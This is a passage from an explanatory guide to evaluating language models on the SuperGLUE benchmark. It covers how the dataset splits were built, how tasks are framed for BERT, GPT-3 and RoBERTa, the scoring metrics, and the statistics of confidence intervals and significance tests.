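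The thesis *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) uses a slightly looser rule that also keeps a passage if its ratings vary little and their average clearly favours one label. This adds 59 passages and raises the number of neutral examples from 37 to 85. The extra labels would be less certain, but CB has so few neutral examples that a handful of them can change its F1 score considerably.

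Even with the stricter rule, the team could have divided the 556 passages differently. It put 250 in the training set, 250 in the test set, and the remaining 56 in the development set.

WSC's test set is small for another reason. Anyone can look up the answers to the public Winograd sentences, so those sentences would have made a poor test set. The creators of the original challenge had privately given the GLUE team new examples from fiction books, and GLUE's pronoun task, WNLI, used 146 of them as its test set. SuperGLUE's WSC test set also has 146 examples from the same source.

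### Private labels and the submission limit

The limit of two submissions a day and six a month protects the private test labels fairly well. A team that changed one WSC answer per submission and checked whether the score rose or fell would need about two years to work out all 146 labels. Changing several answers at once could be faster, but it would still be a lot of trouble for one task.

Some of the test labels can be found or reconstructed even though the organisers do not release them. The ratings for all 1,200 CommitmentBank passages are public, so anyone can apply the 80% rule and reconstruct CB's test labels. Wang and colleagues name four datasets with privately held test data in their GLUE paper, and RTE is not one of them, which suggests that its answers were already available from the original competitions.

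SuperGLUE's rules allow entrants to use only the SuperGLUE versions of the task datasets. Other public versions divide the examples differently, so their training sets may include SuperGLUE's test examples with their labels. For instance, *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* uses a random 70% of the CommitmentBank (CB) for training, which would include about 175 of SuperGLUE's 250 CB test examples. That is fine for the thesis's own experiments, but a model trained this way could not get a fair CB score on SuperGLUE. Entrants also may not use the unlabelled test inputs to develop a system, or let a system share information between test examples.

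### Testing on the development set

A study that compares 20 versions of a model would use up more than three months of allowed submissions. The development labels are public, so many researchers report development scores instead. GLUE has the same problem, and *EmbBERT* uses GLUE's development sets as test sets for this reason.

For BoolQ and ReCoRD, the development set is about as large as the test set. For four other tasks, it is either much smaller than the test set or already very small. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy one answer is worth in each set, and the accuracy that Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT reached.

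| Task | Development examples | Points per answer | BERT | Test examples | Points per answer | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 1.8 | 94.6 | 250 | 0.4 | 83.6 |
| COPA | 100 | 1.0 | 69.0 | 500 | 0.2 | 70.6 |
| WSC | 104 | 1.0 | 68.3 | 146 | 0.7 | 64.3 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 71.6 |

BERT's SuperGLUE score was 72.2 on the development sets and 69.0 on the test sets. CB alone accounts for more than half of that gap. Its F1 fell from 93.7 to 75.7, an even larger drop than in its accuracy. The results do not show how much of the gap is chance and how much comes from differences between the sets. Either way, a new model with a development score of 71 has not beaten BERT's test score of 69.0, and a paper that compares the two is misleading.

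Tuning a model on the development set inflates its score there, and when that set has only 56 examples, as in CB, a couple of lucky answers can decide which version scores best. The usual procedure avoids reporting the inflated score by using the test set for the final result. For example, *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* saves copies of each model during training, picks the one that does best on the development set, and submits only that copy's test answers.

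### WSC's development and test sets

WSC's development sentences are also trickier than its test passages, which come from fiction. Even with more development examples, a team that used them to choose between two models would pick the one that does better on tricky sentences, which may not be the one that does better on the test.

In both sets, about 65% of the answers are "no" (66 of 104 and 95 of 146), but the training set is almost evenly balanced, so a model that has learned that balance may answer "yes" too often on both.

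BERT's 68.3% on the WSC development set is 71 correct answers, five more than always answering "no" would get. On the test set, BERT did slightly worse than always answering "no". Anyone who reports a WSC score should also report the always-"no" score for the same set.

### Keeping some training data back

Researchers who cannot use the test set can still tune and score on separate data. *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension* (2020) held out 23 of MultiRC's 456 training paragraphs, with 275 questions, for development and used the official development set as its test set. Splitting by paragraph is sensible, since questions about the same paragraph would otherwise end up in both the training and development data.

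This works well for MultiRC, BoolQ and ReCoRD, which have plenty of training data. It works much less well for CB, because setting aside 50 of the 250 training examples removes a fifth of the training data, and 50 examples are too few to tune on reliably. For CB, COPA and WSC, it is probably better to fix the training settings in advance, use the same ones for every model, and evaluate on the development set once at the end.

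## Running a model and computing its score

After choosing its test examples, a team has to turn each one into input the model can read, then turn the model's output into an answer the task accepts. These two steps make up the task framing. Two teams can get quite different scores for the same model on the same examples because they framed the task differently.

### Fine-tuning: the BERT baselines

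Wang and colleagues built their main baseline on the large version of BERT. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, so "BERT" in their results refers to eight models. They added a very simple classifier to each copy to convert its output into a label.

BERT takes one sequence of tokens and produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token. BoolQ, CB, RTE and WiC each have two texts to compare, so the team joined them into one sequence with a special marker between them. The classifier uses the representation of another marker, placed at the start of the sequence, as a summary of the whole input. For WiC, the classifier also uses the representation of the word in question.

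COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD questions come with several possible answers. The team joined the context to one answer at a time, so a COPA question becomes two inputs and a MultiRC question with five possible answers becomes five. On COPA, the model gives each input a number, and the answer with the higher number is its prediction. On ReCoRD, the prediction is the most probable name. On MultiRC, the classifier labels each answer separately. On WSC, the model processes the text once, and the classifier uses the representations of the marked pronoun and the marked noun to predict whether the pronoun refers to the noun.

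The team followed the training procedure that BERT's creators had recommended. They used Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001 and at most 10 passes through the training data. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each step.

The second baseline, BERT++, is BERT with extra training on MultiNLI before BoolQ, CB and RTE, and on SWAG before COPA. In SWAG, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation. The entailment tasks gained most, with CB's F1 rising from 75.7 to 84.7 and RTE's accuracy from 71.6 to 79.0. The results table is a better source for these gains than the paper's text, which gives COPA a gain of 8 points when its test score rose by 3.2.

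Researchers still fine-tune models on SuperGLUE in much the same way, but they start from stronger ones. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a small classifier to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models read from left to right, so the classifier uses the representation of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole input. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 86.3 on seven of the eight tasks (the team left out ReCoRD). The average rose to 87.5 when the team also trained the model to reproduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's written explanations of the answers.

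### Few-shot prompting: GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. Each input contained 32 solved examples from the task's training set.

GPT-3's plain-text prompt for CB contained the passage, then "question:" and the statement, then "true, false, or neither?", then "answer:". The WiC prompt contained the two sentences and a question about whether they used the word in the same way. The WSC prompt began with the title "Final Exam with Answer Key", had asterisks around the pronoun, and included a question about what the pronoun referred to. GPT-3 therefore had to name a noun, while BERT had answered yes or no about a noun that was already marked.

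On multiple-choice tasks, the team calculated the probability that the model assigned to each option as the next piece of text and took the most probable option as the answer. On yes-or-no tasks, the team used ordinary words such as "True" and "False" as labels and usually chose between them in the same way.

Comparing total probabilities favors short options, since every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one option has four tokens and a log-probability of −8, and another has eight tokens and a log-probability of −12. The short option has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average per token, at −1.5 against −2. Brown and colleagues compared averages per token on most tasks.

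GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, ahead of BERT's 69.0. On COPA it reached 92.0%, more than 20 points above BERT. But it got only 49.4% on WiC, about the same as guessing, and 75.6% on CB, where BERT had 83.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC without success. They suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two short texts, which would also explain its low scores on CB and RTE.

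GPT-3 used far fewer labelled examples than BERT++, which was trained on about 630,000. But "32 examples" counts only those in a single prompt. On every task except WSC and MultiRC, the team drew a new random set of 32 for each question. CB has 250 test questions and 250 training examples, so GPT-3 was almost certainly given the entire CB training set during the test.

*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) set a stricter limit by choosing 32 labelled examples per task only once. It fine-tuned much smaller models on these examples, each rewritten as a text with a blank to fill in. The models also received up to 20,000 unlabelled training examples per task. This method combines prompting with fine-tuning, so "few-shot" alone is not an adequate description of a paper's results.

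### Prompted tests today

SuperGLUE was designed for fine-tuning and came without prompts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that many older benchmarks have this problem. Researchers have had to adapt them to prompting on their own, and have not always recorded how they did it.

Most teams now use shared software. One of the best-known programs is lm-evaluation-harness, whose beginner's guide, *Your First Task*, includes a complete set-up for BoolQ. The input is the passage, then "Question:" and the question, then "Answer:". The program compares the probabilities the model gives to "no" and "yes" and takes the more probable one as the model's answer. The set-up uses the development set.

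The same program can also list the options with letters and ask for a letter, score the text of each option, let the model answer freely, or have it reason before answering. The user can switch between these formats by changing a few characters in a command. For multiple-choice tasks, the program also reports accuracy both with and without a correction for the length of the options.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the OLMo 2 family of language models, tests each model on 1,000 of BoolQ's 3,270 development questions after giving it five solved examples. It tests every model in two formats, one with lettered options and one that scores the text of each option, and keeps the better result. This makes it easier to compare small models, which often cannot handle the lettered format, with larger ones, but two models' BoolQ scores may come from different formats.

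Testers more often read the answer from a model's probabilities when the model has only been pretrained, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models after pretraining. For models with this later training, testers usually have the model write an answer and check whether it matches the correct one. Sometimes this is the only option, because many companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not reveal its probabilities.

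When a model writes out its response, a program has to find the answer in the text, so testers ask for a fixed format. For example, the prompts in *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge, require the model to end with "Answer:" and a letter. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format usually gets no credit.

Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this newer style, giving it no solved examples and telling it to think step by step. It averaged 86.4 on the seven tasks, almost the same as their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 71.6% on WiC, so prompting can work on the task GPT-3 failed. But on the smaller models, writing out the reasoning was 96 to 142 times slower than using a classifier.

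### How the framing changed WSC scores

BERT scored 64.3% on WSC. Later in 2019, RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining, scored 89%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, saw little other evidence that models had become so much better at reasoning. They hypothesized that much of the improvement came from a change in how the task was framed.

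The BERT baseline estimated the probability that the pronoun referred to the marked noun, without comparing it to other nouns, and answered yes if that probability was above one half. RoBERTa's developers turned the task into multiple choice. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and calculated how well each noun in the sentence would fill it. The model's answer was yes only if the marked noun scored highest.

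Suppose a model reads "Omar lent Felix an umbrella because he had two" and gives Omar a probability of 0.4 and Felix 0.1 of being "he". With the yes-or-no framing, it answers "no" for both nouns and gets Omar wrong. With multiple choice, it picks Omar because his probability is higher, so both answers are right even though its probabilities are the same. SuperGLUE's version of the task doesn't list the candidate nouns, so RoBERTa's developers used software to pick out the other nouns in each sentence.

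To find out which changes mattered, Liu and colleagues tested six framings that lead step by step from BERT's to RoBERTa's. They ran each framing 60 times, randomly choosing the learning rate, the number of training passes, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update) and the random seed each time. They did this with RoBERTa on WSC and on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar sentences, and with BERT on WSC. The table shows the results for RoBERTa on WSC. Each test accuracy combines a framing's five best runs, and the spread is the standard deviation of development accuracy over all 60 runs.

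| Framing | How it works | Test accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | Yes or no, from the marked pronoun and noun (the BERT baseline) | 80 | 4 |
| Substituted noun | Yes or no, after putting the noun in the pronoun's place | 67 | 5 |
| Choice at test time | Trains on one substituted noun at a time, but compares all the nouns when tested | 86 | 6 |
| All nouns in training | Also trains on all the nouns in the sentence, judging each separately | 77 | 8 |
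| Competing nouns | Also makes the nouns compete for probability during training | 77 | 7 |
| Filled blank | Uses the model's pretrained ability to predict missing words (RoBERTa's framing) | 86 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues attribute a gain of 2 to 6 points to multiple choice alone. In their discussion, they report a 6-point gain from "substituted noun" to "choice at test time", but the test accuracies for those framings are 67 and 86. The 6 points match the difference between "marked words" (80) and "choice at test time" (86).

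Switching fully from BERT's framing to RoBERTa's made a bigger difference on the development set, raising accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. BERT's poor result in 2019 was therefore partly due to how the SuperGLUE team had framed the task. RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the same framing, so better pretraining also helped.

The training settings mattered about as much as the framing. Depending on the settings and the random seed, results ranged from chance level to as good as the best published systems. RoBERTa's own framing was the steadiest for RoBERTa, but it did not make BERT's results any steadier. The test accuracies are also shaky, since 9 points on a 146-example test set is only about 13 answers, and Liu and colleagues considered the spread of development results more informative. (A later section looks at how much scores vary between training runs.)

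The study covers a narrow case. Comparing all the nouns at test time did not help on WinoGrande, and the researchers saw no obvious sign of a similar effect in RoBERTa's results on other tasks. They advised benchmark creators to either give everyone the list of nouns or forbid its use, and asked developers to use the same framing as earlier work or say clearly when they don't.

A WSC score therefore depends on both the model and how the task is framed. The highest WSC score that Liu and colleagues mention is 94%, from T5, which writes out the noun that the pronoun refers to. GPT-3 also named the noun and scored 80.1%. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 each answered the question in a different form, so their scores do not show how much of the progress came from the models themselves.

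A prompted model's score can depend heavily on the format of the prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, not their meaning, and found differences of up to 76 points in accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. On a set of easy school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% when they compared the text of the options and 26.5%, close to guessing, when they listed the options with letters. The lower score therefore reflected trouble with the format more than a lack of knowledge.

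### What each task measures

Five tasks (BoolQ, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC) use accuracy alone. The other three have two metrics each.

CB uses accuracy and macro-averaged F1. For any one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the examples with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

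The macro average is the plain mean of the three labels' F1 scores. For example, a system that always gives the most common label gets 48.4% of the CB test set right. Its precision on that label is 0.484 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.652. Its F1 is zero on the other two labels, so the mean is 0.217, or 21.7 on SuperGLUE's scale.

GPT-3's CB scores show why F1 is useful alongside accuracy. Its accuracy was 75.6%, but its F1 was 52.0. It would get that F1 if it got almost no neutral examples right and averaged an F1 of about 78 on the other two labels.

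MultiRC is scored by F1 over all the answer options, often written F1a, and by exact match. F1 is computed for the label "true" only, so marking every option true gives about 61 on the test set and marking every option false gives zero. Exact match is much harsher because a model must judge every option in a question correctly. A model that judged each option correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get all the options right on only about a third of questions with five options. BERT had an F1 of 70.0 but an exact match of 24.0.

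ReCoRD uses exact match and F1 over the words of the name. Exact match gives credit if the model's answer matches any accepted form of the name, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the accepted answer is "Lyndham" and the model answers "Lyndham Council", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3, while exact match is 0. If several forms are accepted, the scorer uses the one that gives the highest result.

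The names of these metrics vary between papers. GPT-3's results list exact match on both MultiRC and ReCoRD as "accuracy", and its MultiRC figure is 30.5. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, a model with 500 million parameters has a MultiRC "accuracy" of 48.6, which is almost certainly the share of individual answer options it judged correctly. Despite its higher figure, the smaller model is not better than GPT-3 at this task. *All You Need is One* (2025), a paper on adapting models efficiently, describes F1a as macro F1, which is a different calculation.

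Researchers who test on the development set can calculate all of these metrics with free code, described in Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SuperGLUE*. For MultiRC, the code returns exact match, F1a and f1_m (an average taken question by question). Only exact match and F1a count toward the SuperGLUE score.

### From eight tasks to one score

To calculate the SuperGLUE score, first average the two metrics for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, so that every task has one score. Then average the eight task scores with equal weight. These are the test results for the three main systems described above:

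| Task | Metric | BERT | BERT++ | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 77.4 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| CB | F1 / accuracy | 75.7 / 83.6 | 84.7 / 90.4 | 52.0 / 75.6 |
| COPA | Accuracy | 70.6 | 73.8 | 92.0 |
| MultiRC | F1a / exact match | 70.0 / 24.0 | 70.0 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 30.5 |
| ReCoRD | F1 / exact match | 72.0 / 71.3 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 91.1 / 90.2 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 71.6 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| WiC | Accuracy | 69.5 | 69.5 | 49.4 |
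| WSC | Accuracy | 64.3 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | | **69.0** | **71.5** | **71.8** |

For BERT++, the CB score is (84.7 + 90.4) / 2 = 87.55, the MultiRC score is (70.0 + 24.1) / 2 = 47.05, and the ReCoRD score is (72.0 + 71.3) / 2 = 71.65. The SuperGLUE score is then:

(79.0 + 87.55 + 73.8 + 47.05 + 71.65 + 79.0 + 69.5 + 64.3) / 8 = 571.85 / 8 ≈ 71.5

A common mistake is to average all 11 metrics at once. This gives BERT++ a score of 70.7, because MultiRC's low exact match then counts for more. The section on ranking covers other reasonable ways to average. Even a system that gives the same answer to every question in a task, and on ReCoRD picks a name from the article by a simple rule, scores 47.1.

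GPT-3 and BERT++ have almost the same SuperGLUE score, but GPT-3 is 15 to 19 points ahead on COPA, ReCoRD and WSC and at least 20 points behind on CB and WiC. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which tasks a paper includes. *All You Need is One* leaves out ReCoRD and WSC and lists F1a as the only metric for MultiRC. Averaging the 2019 and 2020 results that way gives BERT++ 76.5 and GPT-3 71.0, which turns a near tie into a 5.5-point lead for BERT++.

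### What to report with a score

Somebody who wants to reproduce a SuperGLUE score, or compare another model with it, needs to know the following:

- The exact version of the model, and any other labelled data it learned from. BERT++ would look like a better model than BERT if nobody mentioned MultiNLI and SWAG.
- The method. For fine-tuning, this includes the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the number of runs. For prompting, it includes the number of solved examples and whether they stayed the same for every question.
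- The full text of the prompt or input format, and how the team got from the model's output to an answer. If it compared probabilities, it should say whether it corrected for length. If the model wrote its answers, it should give the rule for finding the answer in the text.
- How many prompts or settings the team tried, and on which examples. In *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), researchers criticised earlier few-shot work for choosing settings on the full development set, which can contain far more labelled examples than the 32 that the model supposedly learned from.
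- The tasks, the set (development or test) and the number of examples, if the team used only some of them.
- Both metrics for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, with their names. Even the SuperGLUE paper lists CB's F1 before its accuracy for the test set and after it for the development set.

Papers should report improvements in percentage points or say that they are relative. Xu and colleagues describe a gain of 23.5% on COPA for Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy rose 17 points, from 72.2% to 89.2%.

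Even a complete description of the prompts may not be enough to reproduce a score, according to Biderman and colleagues, who recommend publishing the code as well. A team that uses shared software can largely follow this recommendation by naming the task and the software version. lm-evaluation-harness also gives each task its own version number, which its developers raise whenever a change could affect the results.

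## Working out how much a score could vary by chance

Suppose a model gets 238 of CB's 250 test examples right, an accuracy of 95.2%. Those examples are a sample of the passages that linguists could have collected, and on another 250 of the same kind the model might get 233 right, or 243. Readers mostly care about the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of such examples. A score on a small test set is only a rough estimate of that figure.

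Fine-tuning adds a second source of random variation, because training the same model twice on the same data can produce quite different scores.

### The margin on a single accuracy

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the true accuracy is p, a single answer has an average of p and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of p(1 − p). The variances of n independent answers add up to n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

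SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true p is unknown, so researchers use the measured accuracy in its place. For a score of 95% on the 250-example CB test set, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 250) = 0.0138, or about 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.7 points, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 92 to 98%.

The table gives these margins, in percentage points, at three levels of accuracy.

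| Set | Examples | At 70% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB development | 56 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| COPA development | 100 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| WSC development | 104 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| WSC test | 146 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| CB test | 250 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| RTE development | 277 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| COPA test | 500 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| WiC test | 1,400 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| RTE test | 3,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

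Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. For a score of 93.5% on the RTE test set, the margin is 0.9 points, but the misprinted count of 300 would give 2.8.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful for MultiRC. Its test set has about 1,800 questions on only 166 paragraphs, and a model that misreads a paragraph will probably miss several questions about it. If the results for questions on the same paragraph had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the exact-match score would double and its margin of error would grow by about 40%.

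### Scores close to 100%

The simple formula fails for very high scores on small sets. If a model gets all 56 CB development examples right, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin, even though 56 examples cannot prove that the model never makes a mistake. BERT's 94.6% on that set (53 of 56) has a margin of 5.9 points, so the interval extends to 100.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated test sets whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 examples, the "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to calculate:

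(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range of 85.4% to 98.2% for BERT's 53 out of 56, and 93.6% to 100% for a perfect 56 out of 56. Bowyer and colleagues found that a simple Bayesian interval works about as well. It takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one.

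The bootstrap, which many researchers would use instead, also did badly in these simulations. It redraws the test examples at random, with repeats, thousands of times and measures how much the score varies. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared a wider range of methods on samples of fewer than 100 items. He also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data and advises against the bootstrap for samples that small.

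### Why CB's F1 is noisier than its accuracy

If CB's 37 neutral examples were split in proportion to the size of each set, the test set would have 16 or 17 and the development set about four. The neutral label counts for a third of the macro-averaged F1, so these few examples have a large influence on it.

Suppose the test set has 121 examples of the most common label, 113 of the second and 16 neutral ones, and a system gets all of them right. Its accuracy and F1 are both 100. Now change one answer:

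- If the system confuses the two common labels once, F1 falls by 0.3 points.
- If it gives one neutral example the most common label, recall on neutral drops to 15/16 and F1 falls by 1.2 points.

Accuracy falls by 0.4 points either way. On a development set with four neutral examples, misclassifying one of them lowers F1 by about 5 points and accuracy by 1.8 points.

By the same arithmetic, F1 is less reliable than accuracy. If a system with 95% accuracy finds 12 of the 16 neutral examples and wrongly labels four others neutral, its F1 on that label is 0.75. Chance variation in those few answers gives the macro-averaged F1 a margin of about 5 points, roughly twice the margin on accuracy.

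The standard error formula does not apply to F1, because F1 is not an average of separate right and wrong answers. For a task with two labels, Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts of true and false positives and negatives. They use these counts to draw a few thousand plausible sets of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, calculate F1 for each set, and report the range covering the middle 95% of the F1 values. The same method can be used for CB, which has three labels, with nine counts, one for each combination of correct label and answer. But CB has only 56 development examples, so adding one to each count would noticeably pull the result toward the score expected from random guessing.

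### Comparing two systems on the same examples

A reader can estimate the standard error of the difference between two published accuracies by squaring their standard errors, adding them and taking the square root. Two systems that score about 95% on the CB test set would have to differ by roughly 3.8 points for the gap to exceed the 95% margin of error. This threshold is usually too strict, because both systems answered the same examples and tend to get the same ones wrong.

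McNemar's test uses that fact. It counts only the examples that exactly one system got right. If the systems are equally good, each of these examples is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the real one. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose two systems differ on six CB test examples, with one right and the other wrong on each. If each system is equally likely to be the one that is right, the results are like six coin flips, which can land in 64 ways. In 14 of those, one system is right on at least five examples, so a 5–1 split has a p-value of 14/64, or 0.22. Only two ways give a 6–0 split, so its p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

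| Split | p-value | Mid-p value | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 | 0.22 | 0.125 | 1.6 points | −0.6 to 3.8 |
| 6–0 | 0.03 | 0.016 | 2.4 points | 0.2 to 4.6 |

The ordinary version is slightly too strict, so the mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, counts only half the probability of the exact split that occurred. The intervals use Bonett and Price's method, which he also recommends. The method adds one to each side of the split and two to the number of examples, then applies a formula much like the one for the standard error above.

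The p-value depends on the total number of disagreements as well as the gap. A 20–14 split is also a lead of six examples, or 2.4 points, but its p-value is about 0.39. You therefore cannot tell from two accuracies alone whether a small difference is significant.

On tasks with two possible answers, a team that has two systems' answers can run McNemar's test without the private test labels. Exactly one system is right on each example where the answers differ, so the team can count those examples and use the accuracies from the SuperGLUE website to work out how many of them each system got right. If two systems differ on 12 WSC examples and one gets four more right overall, it is right on eight of the 12 and the other on four, which gives a p-value of about 0.39.

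### How large a difference a test set can reveal

A significance test can indicate a difference between systems that are equally good, or it can miss a real difference. The 0.05 threshold limits the chance of the first error. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, which depends on the size of that difference and the number of examples. Researchers usually want power of at least 80%, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that reaches it.

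Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated this effect for GLUE in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They obtained the answers that ten strong models gave on the test sets and worked out how often such models agree. Then they simulated many comparisons between a leading system and a slightly better one, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often the test detected the difference.

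| GLUE task | Test examples | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Minimum detectable effect | Average gain in papers claiming a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |

The RTE row applies directly to SuperGLUE, which uses the same test set. The WNLI row is the closest guide to WSC, since WNLI is the older version of that task. A system that scores 94.5% on WNLI has only 5.5 points left to gain, so it would need a nearly perfect score to show a detectable improvement.

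A quick calculation gives a similar result. Under McNemar's test, a new system that loses none of the examples the old system got right must still get at least six of the old system's errors right for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of gaining six examples, it must gain about eight on average. Eight examples are 1.6 points on the COPA test set, 3.2 on CB's, 5.5 on WSC's and 14 on the CB development set. These are minimums, since real systems also lose some examples.

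Low power also exaggerates the gains that do reach significance. On WSC's test set, a gain must be at least six examples, or 4.1 points, to be significant. If a new system is truly 2 points better, any significant result in its favour will therefore overstate the gain by a factor of two or more. Card and colleagues warn that this makes published gains on small test sets look larger than they are. They also estimated that only 46% of the improvements in the GLUE papers they surveyed came from comparisons with adequate power.

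Further gains take more test examples to detect as models improve. Bowman and Dahl (2021) note in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors but takes about a hundred times as many examples to detect.

### Variation between training runs

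Everything so far treats the model as fixed, but fine-tuning also has random elements, which a number called the random seed controls. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues measured their effect in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) by fine-tuning the large version of BERT on RTE 625 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

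The standard deviation of development accuracy was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and did about as well as always giving the more common answer. The best run reached 77.3%, compared with the 70.0% and 70.4% that two earlier papers had reported for the same model. Repeating the run and keeping the best result had therefore gained about 7 points, nearly as much as BERT gained on the RTE test set from extra training on MultiNLI.

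The training recipe strongly affects this spread. The table shows RTE development accuracy for BERT-large over 25 seeds. The first three rows come from Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, and the last from *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021).

| Recipe | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT recipe, 3 passes through the data | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
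| Mixout, which randomly falls back on pretrained values during training | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 |
| Mosbach and colleagues' recipe, 20 passes | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| L2-SP, a penalty for moving far from the pretrained values | 70.6 | 1.3 | 73.3 |

Mixout has the highest best run in the table but only the third-highest mean, so a paper that reported only best runs would put it first. Mosbach and colleagues traced the failed runs to vanishing gradients, meaning the signal used to adjust the model's lower layers shrank to almost nothing early in training. They fixed most of the problem by training for longer and restoring a correction step that BERT's creators had left out of the Adam algorithm.

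Averaging over several runs reduces the variation from training but not the variation from the examples. At 67.3% on 277 examples, the standard error from the examples is 2.8 points. A standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs brings the total for one run to about 3.9, which is a slight overestimate because the two sources overlap a little. With 25 runs, the training part falls to about 0.5, but the total cannot fall below 2.8.

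McNemar's test compares two trained models. A significant result does not prove that one training method is better, because two runs of the same method can also differ. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, point out that runs can differ even when their scores are equal. For example, two models can each score 50% by being right on opposite halves of the examples. Du and Nguyen recommend also reporting how often pairs of runs give different answers.

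Scores also vary by chance when researchers pretrain a model and test it by prompting, but few teams can afford to pretrain a model several times to measure this. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the data order or the starting values. The variation between these models' scores closely tracked the variation among the last few saved copies from a single run, which takes almost no extra compute to measure. On one science-question benchmark, the scores of the last 30 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points.

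### The error in the SuperGLUE score

The eight tasks have different examples, so their sampling errors are independent. The standard error of the overall score is therefore the square root of the sum of the eight squared standard errors, divided by 8. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary system that scores about as well as the best entries of 2019 and 2020.

| Task | Assumed score | Standard error, points | Share of the total variance |
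|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 95 | 1.8 | 37% |
| CB (F1 94, accuracy 97) | 95.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| WiC | 77 | 1.1 | 14% |
| COPA | 97 | 0.8 | 7% |
| MultiRC (F1a 88, exact match 63) | 75.5 | 0.7 | 6% |
| BoolQ | 91 | 0.5 | 3% |
| RTE | 93 | 0.5 | 2% |
| ReCoRD | 94 | 0.2 | 1% |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **89.8** | **0.3 to 0.4** | |

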